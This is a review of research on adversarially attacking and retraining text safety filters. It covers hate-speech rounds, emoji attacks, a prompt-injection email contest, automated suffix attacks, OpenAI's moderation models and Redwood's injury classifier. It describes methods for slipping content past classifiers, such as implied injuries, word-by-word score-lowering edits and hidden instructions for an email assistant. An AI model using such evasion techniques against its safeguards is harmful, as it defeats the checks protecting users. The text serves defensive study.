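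Retraining on attacks also lowered precision on the original Wikipedia comments from 85% to 71%, while recall rose from 82% to 86%. For every 1,000 offensive comments, the retrained classifier caught about 45 more and raised about 205 more false alarms. By the previous section's rule for weighing misses against false alarms, retraining is worthwhile if a miss is at least four or five times as bad as a false alarm. About one in ten of these comments was offensive. On a service where offensive comments are rarer, each extra catch would come with more false alarms.

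Part of the loss may come from the threshold, which the researchers adjusted after training to get the best F1 on attack data. Lowering it would cause such a loss even if the classifier had learned nothing. The choice of harmless examples may also have contributed. The workers wrote only offensive messages, and the harmless ones came from friendly small talk between strangers, so figures of speech and the word "not" would have appeared more often in the offensive messages. The classifier trained on ordinary offensive messages was given the same small talk and kept a precision of 82%, but its offensive examples were cruder and easier to distinguish from the harmless ones. The paper tests neither explanation directly. If the second is right, Vidgen and colleagues' minimally changed pairs should help, because they supply harmless texts that resemble the attacks.

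After the third round, the classifier looked hard to beat only because workers had to make each message offensive by itself. Dinan and colleagues next showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply. An encouraging "yes", for example, is usually harmless but is cruel when someone asks whether they should hurt themselves. The average score rose to 2.89, although this classifier had trained on all three earlier rounds. The researchers collected 3,000 of these replies and trained new classifiers on them. The best one had an F1 of 66.4% when it could read the conversation and tell it apart from the reply, and 59.0% when it saw only the reply.

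The low score in round 3 was therefore accurate only for single messages. If users of a real service can refer back to what someone else wrote, a test that doesn't let them do so will make the filter look stronger than it is.

### Four rounds with trained annotators

Vidgen and colleagues' annotators produced 41,255 entries in four months, including about 15,000 minimally changed versions of other entries. The share of entries that the current model misclassified fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 27.7% in round 4, though the pattern is less clear when errors are split by type.

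| Round | All entries | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(The paper's text attaches the last two columns to the wrong labels in places, but only the arrangement shown here matches the totals.)

All of the improvement after round 2 came from fewer false alarms, so the first column is a misleading guide to how well the filter blocks hate. Misses became more common in round 3, when annotators began imitating real hate sites, and were still slightly more common in round 4 than in round 2. The miss rate was highest for entries that supported hateful people, groups or acts, but there were few of these. Indirect hostility had the second-highest miss rate and was much more common. The model missed 40.1% of such entries in round 2 and 53.8% in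 round 3, and their share of the hateful entries also grew. For direct insults to a group, the miss rate barely changed, from 28.7% to 29.2%.

Comparing rounds is difficult for other reasons too. Annotators became more skilled over time, so Vidgen and colleagues think the figures understate the model's improvement. But annotators had no live feedback while writing the minimally changed versions, which made up half the entries from round 2 onward. Those entries probably fooled the model less often, so some of the drop after round 1 may be due to the change in method.

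Testing each version of the model on the same held-out texts avoids these problems. On the round 4 test set, the F1 (averaged over hateful and harmless text) was 60.9% for the model trained only on public datasets. Adding round 1 to the training data left it at 60.9%, although doing so had raised the score on round 1's own test set from 45% to 90%. Round 1 consisted of whatever annotators could think of to beat one model. F1 rose to 74.8% with round 2 and 76.0% with round 3. Round 2 introduced the weak points, the pairs and more thorough checking all at once, so it is impossible to tell from these results which of them made the difference.

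The researchers also ran each model on *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a separate diagnostic test. It contains 3,728 short cases in 29 groups, each testing one ability. Eighteen groups are hateful, covering threats, slurs, altered spellings and so on. The other eleven are harmless but resemble hate, for instance because they quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues chose the groups by reading earlier research and interviewing 21 people who deal with online hate at 16 charities and campaign groups. They left out anything without a clear answer, such as jokes. Five annotators labelled each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, Röttger and colleagues dropped the case and every other case from the same template.

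This design exposes filters that react to particular words. Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, got 90% of the hateful cases right but only 48% of the harmless ones. It got 16% right among cases that quote hate to denounce it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the test to ten more languages.

Vidgen and colleagues' models went from 60% accuracy on HateCheck before the first round to 95% for the version that annotators attacked in the last round. The starting score was very low, since 69% of the cases are hateful and a filter that flagged everything would have scored 69%. After one round, the model scored 91% on hateful cases but only 67% on harmless ones, which was lower than its score on harmless cases before any retraining. The final model scored 95% on hateful cases and 93% on harmless ones.

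Some of the rise probably reflects overlap between the training data and the test. The weak points that annotators received in round 2 are much the same as the ones HateCheck covers, and 21 entries matched HateCheck cases apart from capitals and punctuation. HateCheck's cases are also short and simple, averaging nine words. Vidgen and colleagues say that a high score only indicates that the model lacks certain weaknesses.

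They did not test the retrained models on ordinary posts, so there are no precision figures to compare with those from 2019. Goldzycher and colleagues did run such a test, for German. Their four rounds raised F1 by 18 to 20 points on held-out attacks and on the German version of HateCheck, while performance on ordinary web posts dropped slightly once they included the second round. That is a much better trade-off than Dinan and colleagues got, although Goldzycher and colleagues' measure averages both classes, so it could hide a loss of precision on hate speech.

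### How quickly the gains level off

*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) continued from those four rounds with hate expressed in emoji, which the model had hardly seen. Ten annotators wrote entries for three weeks, and the model was retrained after each week. At first, more than 60% of entries fooled the model, 35 percentage points more than in the last text-only round, so four rounds of training on difficult text had given it little protection against emoji that replaced the same words.

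One round of retraining on about 2,000 entries cut the share of entries that fooled the model by 24 points and raised its F1 on held-out emoji attacks from 49% to 77%, with almost no loss on text-only attacks. The next round reduced the share by only one more point. F1 stayed at about 76% after both remaining retrainings, so roughly a quarter of the held-out entries still fooled the model.

It is hard to tell from this whether further rounds would have been wasted. Kirk and colleagues say that annotators can run out of ideas and start producing simple or unrealistic entries, and more of these would teach the model little. Varying the methods, as Goldzycher and colleagues did, is one response to this problem. Dinan and colleagues' switch to conversations had a similar effect because it gave workers something new to exploit.

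Rounds also become more expensive as the filter improves, because attackers fail more often and each miss they find takes more paid time. Kiela and colleagues report that each example in one language-understanding dataset cost about $1 to write and check when writers had to fool a model, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 in two similar datasets where they didn't. The rising cost gives developers a financial reason to stop when the remaining misses are hardest to find, even if those misses are harmful.

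### Rounds against filters built on language models

The filters in these studies had at most a few hundred million parameters, and the main results date from 2019 to 2024. Many newer filters use much larger language models. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these in a two-phase public contest on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI assistant will read so that it does something its user didn't ask for. Contestants hid the instructions in an email, and an attack succeeded if the email got past the filter and made the assistant send a message.

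That definition removes most of the labelling problem. Hate speech has no equivalent test, but here a program can check whether the assistant sent the message, so nobody has to argue about whether an email was an attack.

The first phase attracted 370,724 submissions from 621 registered participants. They knew which defence they were attacking, received feedback on every submission and faced no penalty for failing. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, which drew another 90,916 submissions. They also blocked close paraphrases of first-phase attacks, which forced participants to find new ones and dealt with the template problem automatically. But because of this blocking, a lower success rate in the second phase would not show that the filters themselves had improved.

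One of the filters was a general language model instructed to flag injected commands. Developers can repair such a filter by rewriting its instructions instead of retraining it, as the organisers did between the phases. It caught 99.4% of attacks, while the text classifiers caught between 60% and 68%. Attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it, which is a modest improvement against people who can submit as often as they like. The organisers had set the classifiers' thresholds to keep false alarms below 5% on their test emails, a rate that would still be far too high for most email services.

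About 29,000 different emails made the assistant send the message, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defence. The attacks that the filters caught were substantially more likely to work on the assistant than the ones they missed, apparently because disguising an attack made it weaker. A test that counts every text that gets past the filter will therefore include some attacks that would have done no harm.

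## Whether retraining on attacks helps against anything else

Retraining made the filters in the earlier projects better at catching new attacks, but the people who wrote those attacks were similar to those who wrote the training attacks, and they worked in the same setting under the same rules. A filter in use also has to handle ordinary text, different attackers and kinds of attack that nobody tried during the rounds. Retraining might help with all of these, or it might only teach the filter to recognize how one group of people writes attacks.

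### One round of attacks and twelve outside tests

The best-known reasons for doubt come from question answering, in which a model reads a short passage and picks out the words that answer a question. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a newer model called ELECTRA, or questions with no model to fool. All three groups used the same Wikipedia passages and earned the same base pay of $0.75 per five questions. Workers trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong.

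Kaushik and colleagues trained some models on adversarial questions and others on the same number of ordinary questions. The first group usually did better on adversarial questions from an earlier project. One model, RoBERTa, got about 6 to 10 percentage points more of those questions exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones.

On twelve outside datasets, the result usually reversed. BERT did significantly better with ordinary training questions on nine of them, and by more than ten points on six of those nine. Adversarial training often helped on one outside dataset, DROP, but DROP's questions also had to fool a model. Filter developers usually add attacks to their old training data, and Kaushik and colleagues tested that too. The gap narrowed, but adding ordinary questions still worked better on many of the datasets.

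The workers' incentives probably explain much of this. In one sample of ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". Among the questions that fooled BERT, the counts were 50 and 159. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so workers who were paid for its mistakes asked about other things. Training data made from their successes therefore contained few questions of a kind that people often ask. Attackers on a content filter likewise stop writing the crude abuse it already blocks, so a collection of successful attacks will contain little of it.

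Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on a random sample of all the adversarial writers' questions, including those the model had answered correctly. These models typically did better on both adversarial and outside tests than models trained only on successful attacks. This result supports Vidgen and colleagues' decision to keep attacks that failed to fool their hate-speech filter.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

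Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that the trouble was stopping after one round of attacks and retraining. They ran twenty rounds on textual inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a paragraph. To keep the cost down, they used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever and the family of the physicist Michael Faraday.

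The researchers ran three versions of the experiment side by side, each with its own crowdworkers, who wrote 550 statements per round. In the ordinary version, workers saw no model. In the fixed-model version, workers tried to fool a model that stayed the same. In the updated-model version, the researchers retrained the model after every round on everything its workers had written so far.

Workers trying to fool a model earned a bonus for each statement that fooled it, if other workers confirmed the label. Three people checked each statement. If they disagreed, two more checked it, and the researchers kept it only if four of the five agreed. Of the 11,000 statements in each version, the researchers kept 7,684 in the ordinary version and 6,911 in the updated-model version.

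For the final test, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 new statements about the same paragraphs, without trying to fool a model. Fifteen crowdworkers labelled each statement. The researchers dropped 21 statements because nine or fewer workers had chosen the intended answer.

Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but its gains soon levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on updated-model data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the ordinary-data model. The model trained on fixed-model data scored between the two, and people scored 93.2%. An adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so comparing equal numbers of statements favours adversarial data. Wallace and colleagues still considered adversarial data better value, because a smaller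 amount of it helped more than a large amount of ordinary data.

The updated-model statements were longer and more varied, and their grammar became more complex from round to round. Their labels also seemed harder to predict without the paragraph. A model given only the statement predicted the label correctly 75.4% of the time for ordinary statements and 69.7% for updated-model ones. Part of that difference comes from label balance, since always choosing the more common label would have been right about 58% and 55% of the time, respectively.

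These results conflict less with the question-answering study than they first appear to. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage in their BERT data and tested on other people's datasets. Wallace and colleagues had nearly 700 training statements per paragraph and tested on the same ten paragraphs. Twenty rounds of attacks improved their model on those paragraphs, but on two outside datasets all three of their final models did about equally well, and no better than the model they had started from.

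That limits what the experiment shows about moderation. People send a filter text about anything, and no developer could collect hundreds of attacks on every subject. Forbidden text is also rare in normal use, whereas the two labels here were nearly balanced. The expert test does show that training on attacks can help with text that nobody wrote to fool a model, at least when the subject is familiar. Because that test was not adversarial, it does not show how the final model would do against new attackers.

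Developers who expect to replace their model may care more about what happened when Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data. Its accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary data and 85.8% with updated-model data, or about 16% fewer errors. Attacks written against one model were therefore still useful for training another, but the advantage was smaller.

### Learning the signs of an attack

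A classifier can use anything that separates the two labels in its training data. Suppose that everyone in one round disguises insults as restaurant reviews, and that none of the harmless training texts is a restaurant review. The filter can then catch all of those attacks by blocking restaurant reviews. It will also do very well on held-out attacks from that round, because they are restaurant reviews too. But it has learned nothing about insults, so the next disguise will work as well as before. It will also block genuine restaurant reviews. A milder version of this problem may have contributed to the precision loss in the 2019 study of offensive messages.

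*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes several false cues that OpenAI found in its own moderation filter. Staff red-teamed each new version before release. They found that a "#" raised a text's hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples came from academic collections of tweets. The filter also gave high scores to texts containing words such as "black", whether the text was about people or cats.

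The phrase "all immigrants" could also be enough for the classifier to label a text hateful. Of the 21 training examples with that phrase, 17 were hateful. These examples came from HateCheck, which repeats phrases across its test cases. The repetition is useful in a diagnostic test, but a classifier trained on the cases can learn false cues from it.

Markov and colleagues also searched for such cues automatically. A program removed pieces of a training text as long as the filter's score stayed at or above 0.8, and recorded what was left. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. The researchers estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments really were unsafe. The rest included stray punctuation, and some long fragments suggested that the filter had memorised whole examples. The method works well for cues made of particular words, but would probably be less useful for a cue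 such as tone, which is spread across the whole text.

### Leaving out one kind of attack

A held-out attack test checks more directly whether a filter has learned to recognize the forbidden content. The tester sorts the attacks by kind, retrains the filter on all but one kind, and measures how many attacks of the omitted kind get through. Splitting the attacks at random does not work because it puts every kind in both the training and test data.

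The miss rate on the missing kind is hard to interpret by itself, since some kinds are simply harder to catch. The tester can compare it with the rates before retraining and after retraining on everything:

$$T_k=\frac{m_0-m_{-k}}{m_0-m_{+k}}$$

Here $m_0$ is the miss rate on attacks of kind $k$ before any retraining, $m_{-k}$ is the rate after retraining on all other kinds, and $m_{+k}$ is the rate after retraining on all kinds including $k$. Every rate should be measured on attacks that were not in the training data. Suppose the miss rate falls from 80% to 20% when the training data include kind $k$, but only to 65% when they do not. Then $T_k$ is 15/60, so retraining on the other kinds alone gave a quarter of the full reduction.

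A filter could also get a high $T_k$ by blocking anything unusual, so the tester should run it on harmless texts in the same style as the attacks and count the false alarms.

The result also depends on how much the kind of attack left out of training differs from the kinds included. A filter trained on five ways of altering spelling may well cope with a sixth, but that is little evidence of how it would handle sarcasm. The first week of the emoji project was in effect a harder test of this sort, because the filter had trained only on attacks in words, and most entries fooled it.

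*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports more controlled tests with automated attacks. The version published in 2025 covers classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and six tasks, including detecting spam and judging film reviews. In the main attack, a program used the classifier's internal calculations to choose a short string of text and added it to the end of the input. The researchers measured how often this changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

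Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model had more than fifty times as many parameters as another but was easier to fool. On an artificial task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and with more rounds it dropped below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computing power.

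Unlike in the 2019 study, accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. The clean texts in each round probably helped. The type of attack may also matter, because an odd string at the end of an email looks much less like ordinary writing than an indirect insult does.

The researchers then changed the attack after training. Models that had trained on the main attack gave these results:

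| Attack used in the test | Did the protection carry over? |
|---|---|
| The same attack with more computing power | Yes, at every size |
| A different and weaker way of choosing the string | Yes, at every size |
| The same method, with the string placed 90% of the way through the text | Mostly for large models, less for small ones |
| The same method, with the string placed at the start | Not effectively at any size |

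A spam message is still spam with the string at the start, so a classifier that had learned to judge the message and ignore the string should still have caught it. These models had probably learned partly where the string appeared in training. The researchers ran the last test only once per model because it took a lot of resources, but the failure affected models of every size.

Training on a weak attack also gave limited protection against a strong one. After small models were trained on random strings, the main attack still succeeded up to 75% of the time, compared with more than 95% before, and large models improved even less. Training a filter on weak automated attacks may therefore not make it resist stronger ones.

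These success rates do not predict what human red-teamers would achieve, because people usually cannot see a filter's internal calculations and they write readable sentences. But people can change much more about an attack than the position of a string. If moving the string was enough to defeat the training, a filter retrained on one team's attacks may well have trouble with another team's.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computing attackers and developers use. When the developer of a spam classifier doubled the computing used for adversarial training, an attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep fooling the classifier 2% of the time. This advantage for the attacker appeared at every model size, but it was smaller for larger models. If that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more computing than defending. This is an extrapolation from attacks the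 developer had trained against, and the attacker's advantage was larger when the attack was new.

### OpenAI's moderation filter and its successors

Red-teaming played only a small part in the working filter that Markov and colleagues describe. The filter covered eight categories, including hate, self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Some of these were very rare, and self-harm made up only 0.04% of sampled prompts. To find more examples, the team used the filter's own scores to choose which texts people should label. About 40% of the chosen texts belonged to at least one forbidden category, compared with 3.4% of texts picked at random. The team used red-teaming only at the end, to check for weaknesses that the test data had not revealed.

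To correct the false cues, the team wrote sentence templates and filled them with either a group of people or an object. As in Vidgen and colleagues' minimally changed pairs, the same insult was hateful when aimed at a group but harmless when aimed at an object such as a blanket. On real traffic, adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

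Adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic then raised the score to 0.843. The score for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093 when the team added the artificial examples. These figures cover all the artificial examples together, so they do not show how much red-teaming contributed. But they suggest that a developer who wants better results on ordinary text should label more of it.

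OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a replacement moderation model built on the general-purpose model GPT-4o and described it as more accurate, especially in languages other than English. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still lists it as the model behind the company's free moderation service. OpenAI has also released a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, in the company's early tests, this classifier could give reviewers 48% fewer images while catching roughly as many abusive ones.

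In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of filters that read a written policy along with each text and reason their way to a verdict. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, an ordinary classifier is not given the rules and has to infer them from labelled examples, so it can learn a false cue instead. Reading the policy should make the new filters less dependent on the quirks of a particular set of examples, but false cues remain possible because OpenAI trained the internal tool they are based on to match experts' verdicts.

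OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for both models on the test set from the 2022 project. On a harder internal test, which counted an answer as correct only if it was right under several policies at once, the larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than either safeguard model.

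Reasoning about every text is also slow and expensive. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses its internal reasoning model only on the texts they pick out. A disguised text that gets past the small classifier never reaches the reasoning model, so the small classifier still needs adversarial testing.

In the 2025 evaluation, OpenAI used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) to test whether gpt-oss-safeguard would give unsafe answers as a chatbot, a use OpenAI advises against. A filter that refuses every such request can still misjudge a disguised text when classifying it.

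## A filter meant never to fail: the injury experiment of 2022

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, made one of the most direct attempts to bring a text filter's failures close to zero by having people attack it. The filter, which Ziegler and colleagues reported on in 2022, was meant to catch descriptions of injury in stories. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied many of the attackers, gave the target as 99.999% reliability, at a time when 95% or 99% was normal. Redwood was worried about future AI systems that could cause a catastrophe with a single wrong action, and it used injuries in stories as a harmless stand-in because ordinary people could recognise a failure.

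### The generator, the filter and the stories

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. The filter, a DeBERTa classifier with 304 million parameters, then scored the new sentence. If the score was above the threshold, the generator produced another sentence, up to a limit of 100 tries. The researchers did not train the generator to avoid describing injuries, so only the filter could keep them out.

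The stories came from a 300-gigabyte archive of fan fiction. The team accidentally trained the generator mostly on stories that came early in the archive's alphabetical order, many of them about a teenage spy called Alex Rider. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the ordinary test may therefore have covered only a narrow range of injuries.

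The first training set contained 166,210 snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation. About 10% were injurious. To get that many, the researchers searched the stories with word rules, such as "sliced" near a weapon but not near food. They drew the 100,033 snippets for the ordinary test without this search, and only 2.4% of those were injurious.

More than 100 people labelled snippets, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* reports that the guidance on edge cases was eight pages long. Injuries to vampires counted, for example, but not injuries to zombies.

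### Three kinds of attack

In the first attack, contractors worked on a web page with no help except the classifier's live score. They wrote an opening and a continuation, and could submit the text if it scored below 5% and they believed it described an injury. Surge AI found that the best attackers had a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience. Euphemisms and double negatives failed from the start. Attackers did better when they implied an injury without stating it, or described it in figurative language.

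This produced 1,492 training texts. Labellers judged only 46% of them injurious, although the attackers had thought they all were. The rejected texts still went into the training data, where they may have helped the classifier by giving it examples of harmless writing in the style of an attack.

The second attack used GPT-3 to rewrite the handwritten attacks from the first with new names and details. The researchers kept the versions that the classifier accepted, usually 5 to 10 for each original. People then labelled these, which takes much less time than writing them. Only 21% of the resulting 12,514 training texts were injurious, presumably because many rewrites no longer included the injury.

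For the third attack, Ziegler and colleagues built a tool for editing texts that described an injury. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements from another language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The contractor had to choose replacements that kept the injury in the text.

The paper includes a log of one such attack. The text's score fell from 67% to 27% after eight minutes and to 6.6% after fifteen. Some manual edits then raised it, and further suggestions from the tool lowered it again. After 23 minutes it was 0.2%, low enough to pass. Attacks of this kind added 4,904 training texts, 62% of them injurious.

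The researchers also tried to train a language model to write attacks, but they had no automatic way to check whether its texts described injuries. (A program that could do that reliably would have been a better filter than the one they were attacking.) So they rewarded the model for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. The resulting texts were too similar to each other, and the disagreement was often a false alarm by one classifier rather than a miss by the other.

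### Twice as long to break

To measure what each set of attacks contributed, the researchers trained four classifiers. The first was trained only on fan fiction snippets, and each later one added another of the three sets. The researchers removed one snippet for every attack they added, so all four classifiers trained on 166,210 texts. Attacks made up about 11% of the last classifier's training data.

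Contractors then used the tool to attack all four classifiers for 14 days. Each day the researchers assigned each contractor a classifier without saying which one it was. They recorded working time with a clock that stopped after five minutes of inactivity. They then divided the total time by the number of successful attacks to get the time to break, the average working time an attacker needs to find one miss. A smaller experiment measured how long contractors without the tool took to break the first and last classifiers.

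| | First classifier | Last classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Without the tool, training on attacks multiplied the time it took to break the filter by 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. The time may therefore have increased by only 50%, or it may have more than tripled.

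Even a reliable doubling of the time it takes to find a miss is a small gain for a filter that is never supposed to fail. In an eight-hour day, a contractor with the tool would still find about 18 misses in the last classifier, compared with about 37 in the first.

The researchers also ran each classifier on the attacks that had fooled the others. The last classifier caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier versions, but attacks aimed at the last one worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Retraining therefore fixed some weaknesses without adding many new ones. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues had found the same with offensive messages.

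On ordinary text, retraining made no measurable difference. Of the 2,447 injurious snippets in the test, three of the classifiers missed two each and the other missed three, which is too few misses to rank them. All the misses came from four texts. One was a clear case that mentioned a character's death, and only the last classifier caught it. The last classifier's two misses were both debatable. One depended on whether a man who had looked unwell was hurt or just drunk.

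Ziegler and colleagues reported that the successful attacks also became less egregious as training went on. The evidence for this is thin, because it rests on the blind rating of ten texts per classifier. Only one person rated them, so it is unclear how much another reader would have agreed. The worst sampled text for the first classifier stated that someone had lost a hand, while the worst for the last classifier only implied that a character's father had died. But the sampling missed the worst failures, which can easily happen with only ten texts per classifier.

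### Why a threshold of 0.2% was affordable

The low miss rate on ordinary text came mostly from the threshold. Ziegler and colleagues chose it by testing how strict the filter could be before the stories got worse. Raters compared a sentence from the filtered generator with one from the unfiltered generator and picked the better continuation. If filtering didn't reduce quality, the filtered generator would win 50% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

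The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%, which gave thresholds between 0.17% and 0.21%. In a check on 5,000 new openings, the filtered sentences won between 49.2% and 49.6% of comparisons.

At these thresholds, the filters rejected 24.5% to 27.8% of harmless text, or about ten harmless snippets for every injurious one they rejected. By the earlier threshold formula, 0.2% suits someone who thinks a miss is about 500 times as bad as a false alarm, provided the scores are calibrated. The ratio of 500 applies to the least suspicious text the filter rejects, while the ratio of ten is an average over everything it rejects.

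The scores were probably not calibrated. The training data had a higher share of injurious texts than ordinary stories do, and the researchers repeated the injurious ones up to five times to balance the two classes. If the proportions were the only difference, a score of 0.2% from the first classifier would correspond to a real probability of about 0.01% to 0.04%. The threshold would then suit someone who thinks a miss is thousands of times as bad as a false alarm.

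A false alarm did so little harm because the generator could write another sentence. It had to write between 2 and 2.5 sentences for each one the filter accepted, and readers never saw the rejected ones. A filter on people's messages cannot replace a blocked harmless message with another that says what the sender meant, and few people would use a service that blocked a quarter of what they wrote.

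Ziegler told Filan that it is fairly easy to find a good continuation without an injury because a story can go in many directions. He expected a strict threshold to do more damage on tasks with less freedom, where trying again works less well. Even with stories, the filter rejected all 100 continuations tried for some openings. Some of these openings already described blood or death.

Filtering can also change what the stories are about. In one example from Astral Codex Ten, the only continuation that passed was an author's note to readers. Such notes rarely mention injuries, so the filter was more likely to let them through. The article suggests instead that the generator had discovered them as a way to avoid violence, but the researchers had not trained it on the filter's verdicts.

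Retrying also gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that a share $q$ of the possible continuations of an opening are injurious, and that the filter misses a share $m$ of those and rejects a share $f$ of the harmless ones. If the generator keeps trying until the filter accepts something, the chance that the accepted sentence is injurious is

$$\frac{q\,m}{q\,m+(1-q)(1-f)}$$

With $m$ at 0.1% and $f$ at 25%, an opening with 2% injurious continuations leads to an injury about 1 time in 37,000. If the opening is a sword fight and 90% of its continuations are injurious, the chance rises to about 1 in 84, even though the filter's error rates are the same.

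A plain count of misses in a random sample gives too little weight to dangerous openings. To correct for this, Ziegler and colleagues generated 100 continuations of each opening and estimated the share $p(x)$ that the filter would accept. They gave each accepted snippet in the test a weight of $1/p(x)$. They estimated that about 1 in 33,000 sentences that passed the first filter were injurious, compared with about 1 in 45,000 that passed the last. Both estimates are very uncertain, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

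Without a filter, about 1 sentence in 40 described an injury, so the first filter had already cut the rate roughly 800-fold before it was trained on any attacks. About 99.998% of the sentences the last filter accepted were safe, and it caught 99.92% of injuries. Both figures are below the target of 99.999%.

### The team's second thoughts

Redwood first announced these results as progress. In September 2022, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the announcement's tone was too positive, and expressed regret for giving a misleading impression of how much the team had achieved. The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not reduced their rate.

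It had not removed plain failures either. After the paper came out, a member of the team used the tool to write a text that surrounds a character's unmistakable death with unrelated material. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, below the threshold. Finding it took about 40 minutes. In a later version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues describe a similar text that took about an hour to find.

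These are single cases, so they don't show the average time to find a plain failure. But the contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find any miss, and most of the misses they found were borderline. A skilled attacker who knew the classifier well could find a much worse failure without taking much longer.

The post also reports that the classifier had not learned its training attacks very well. The researchers ran it on held-out attacks written with the tool, most of which labellers had judged injurious. With the threshold at 50% instead of 0.2%, it marked more than 99% of them as safe. Yet Ziegler and colleagues found very few misses on such texts at the strict thresholds. Training had apparently raised the scores of these attacks enough to block them, without teaching the classifier to recognise most of them as injuries. dmz attributes this to the model being too small to learn much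 from about 6,000 attacks.

The classifier may also have learned to spot the tool's style, since text edited word by word from a list of suggestions often reads oddly. According to the post, much of the measured improvement probably came from this. If so, the longer time to break would hold for attackers with the same tool but would be weak evidence of robustness against anyone else. The contractors without the tool also took about twice as long to break the last classifier, which suggests that some of the improvement was more general. However, they were writing for the same project, and the last classifier had also trained on attacks written without the tool.

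### What the instructions asked for

The contractors were told to get the score as low as possible while still describing an injury. The easiest way to do that is to make the injury slight or doubtful, because such texts score lower than ones that plainly describe an injury. The dmz post therefore attributes the borderline results to the instructions, not the contractors. Few of the training attacks contained plain injuries in strange surroundings, so it is not surprising that the classifier still missed them.

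A labelling mistake made the problem worse. A misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labels left the "Unsure" option out of the final tests. Labellers had to choose yes or no, so many borderline attacks were counted as confirmed misses.

The wide definition of injury also contributed. Ziegler told Filan that he would have preferred to train the filter on a wide definition and judge it on a narrower one. A filter trained to block anything that might be an injury would then have some margin for error when tested only on clear injuries. The project used the wide definition for both, so the test included many texts on which reasonable readers could disagree.

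The researchers who found plain failures had the same tool as the contractors but were looking for something different. The instructions are therefore a likely cause of the difference in results, though the researchers' greater knowledge of the classifier may also have contributed. Contractors tended to reuse a handful of strategies, and Ziegler thought there were almost certainly others they had not tried.

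Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested the effect of instructions more systematically. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some had no definition of harmful content, while others had detailed criteria for each category.

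They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises with human attackers to target physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy, with three levels of detail for each. The broadest level named only the general harm, the middle level named a subtype such as loss of life, and the narrowest added one specific example. This gave 45 sets of instructions. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each set and sent them to five chatbots, for 22,500 attacks in total. The attacking model and its method stayed the same throughout.

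Attacks succeeded more often with the broadest and narrowest instructions than with those in between, and more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. They also succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples, and less often when the instructions defined the harm explicitly.
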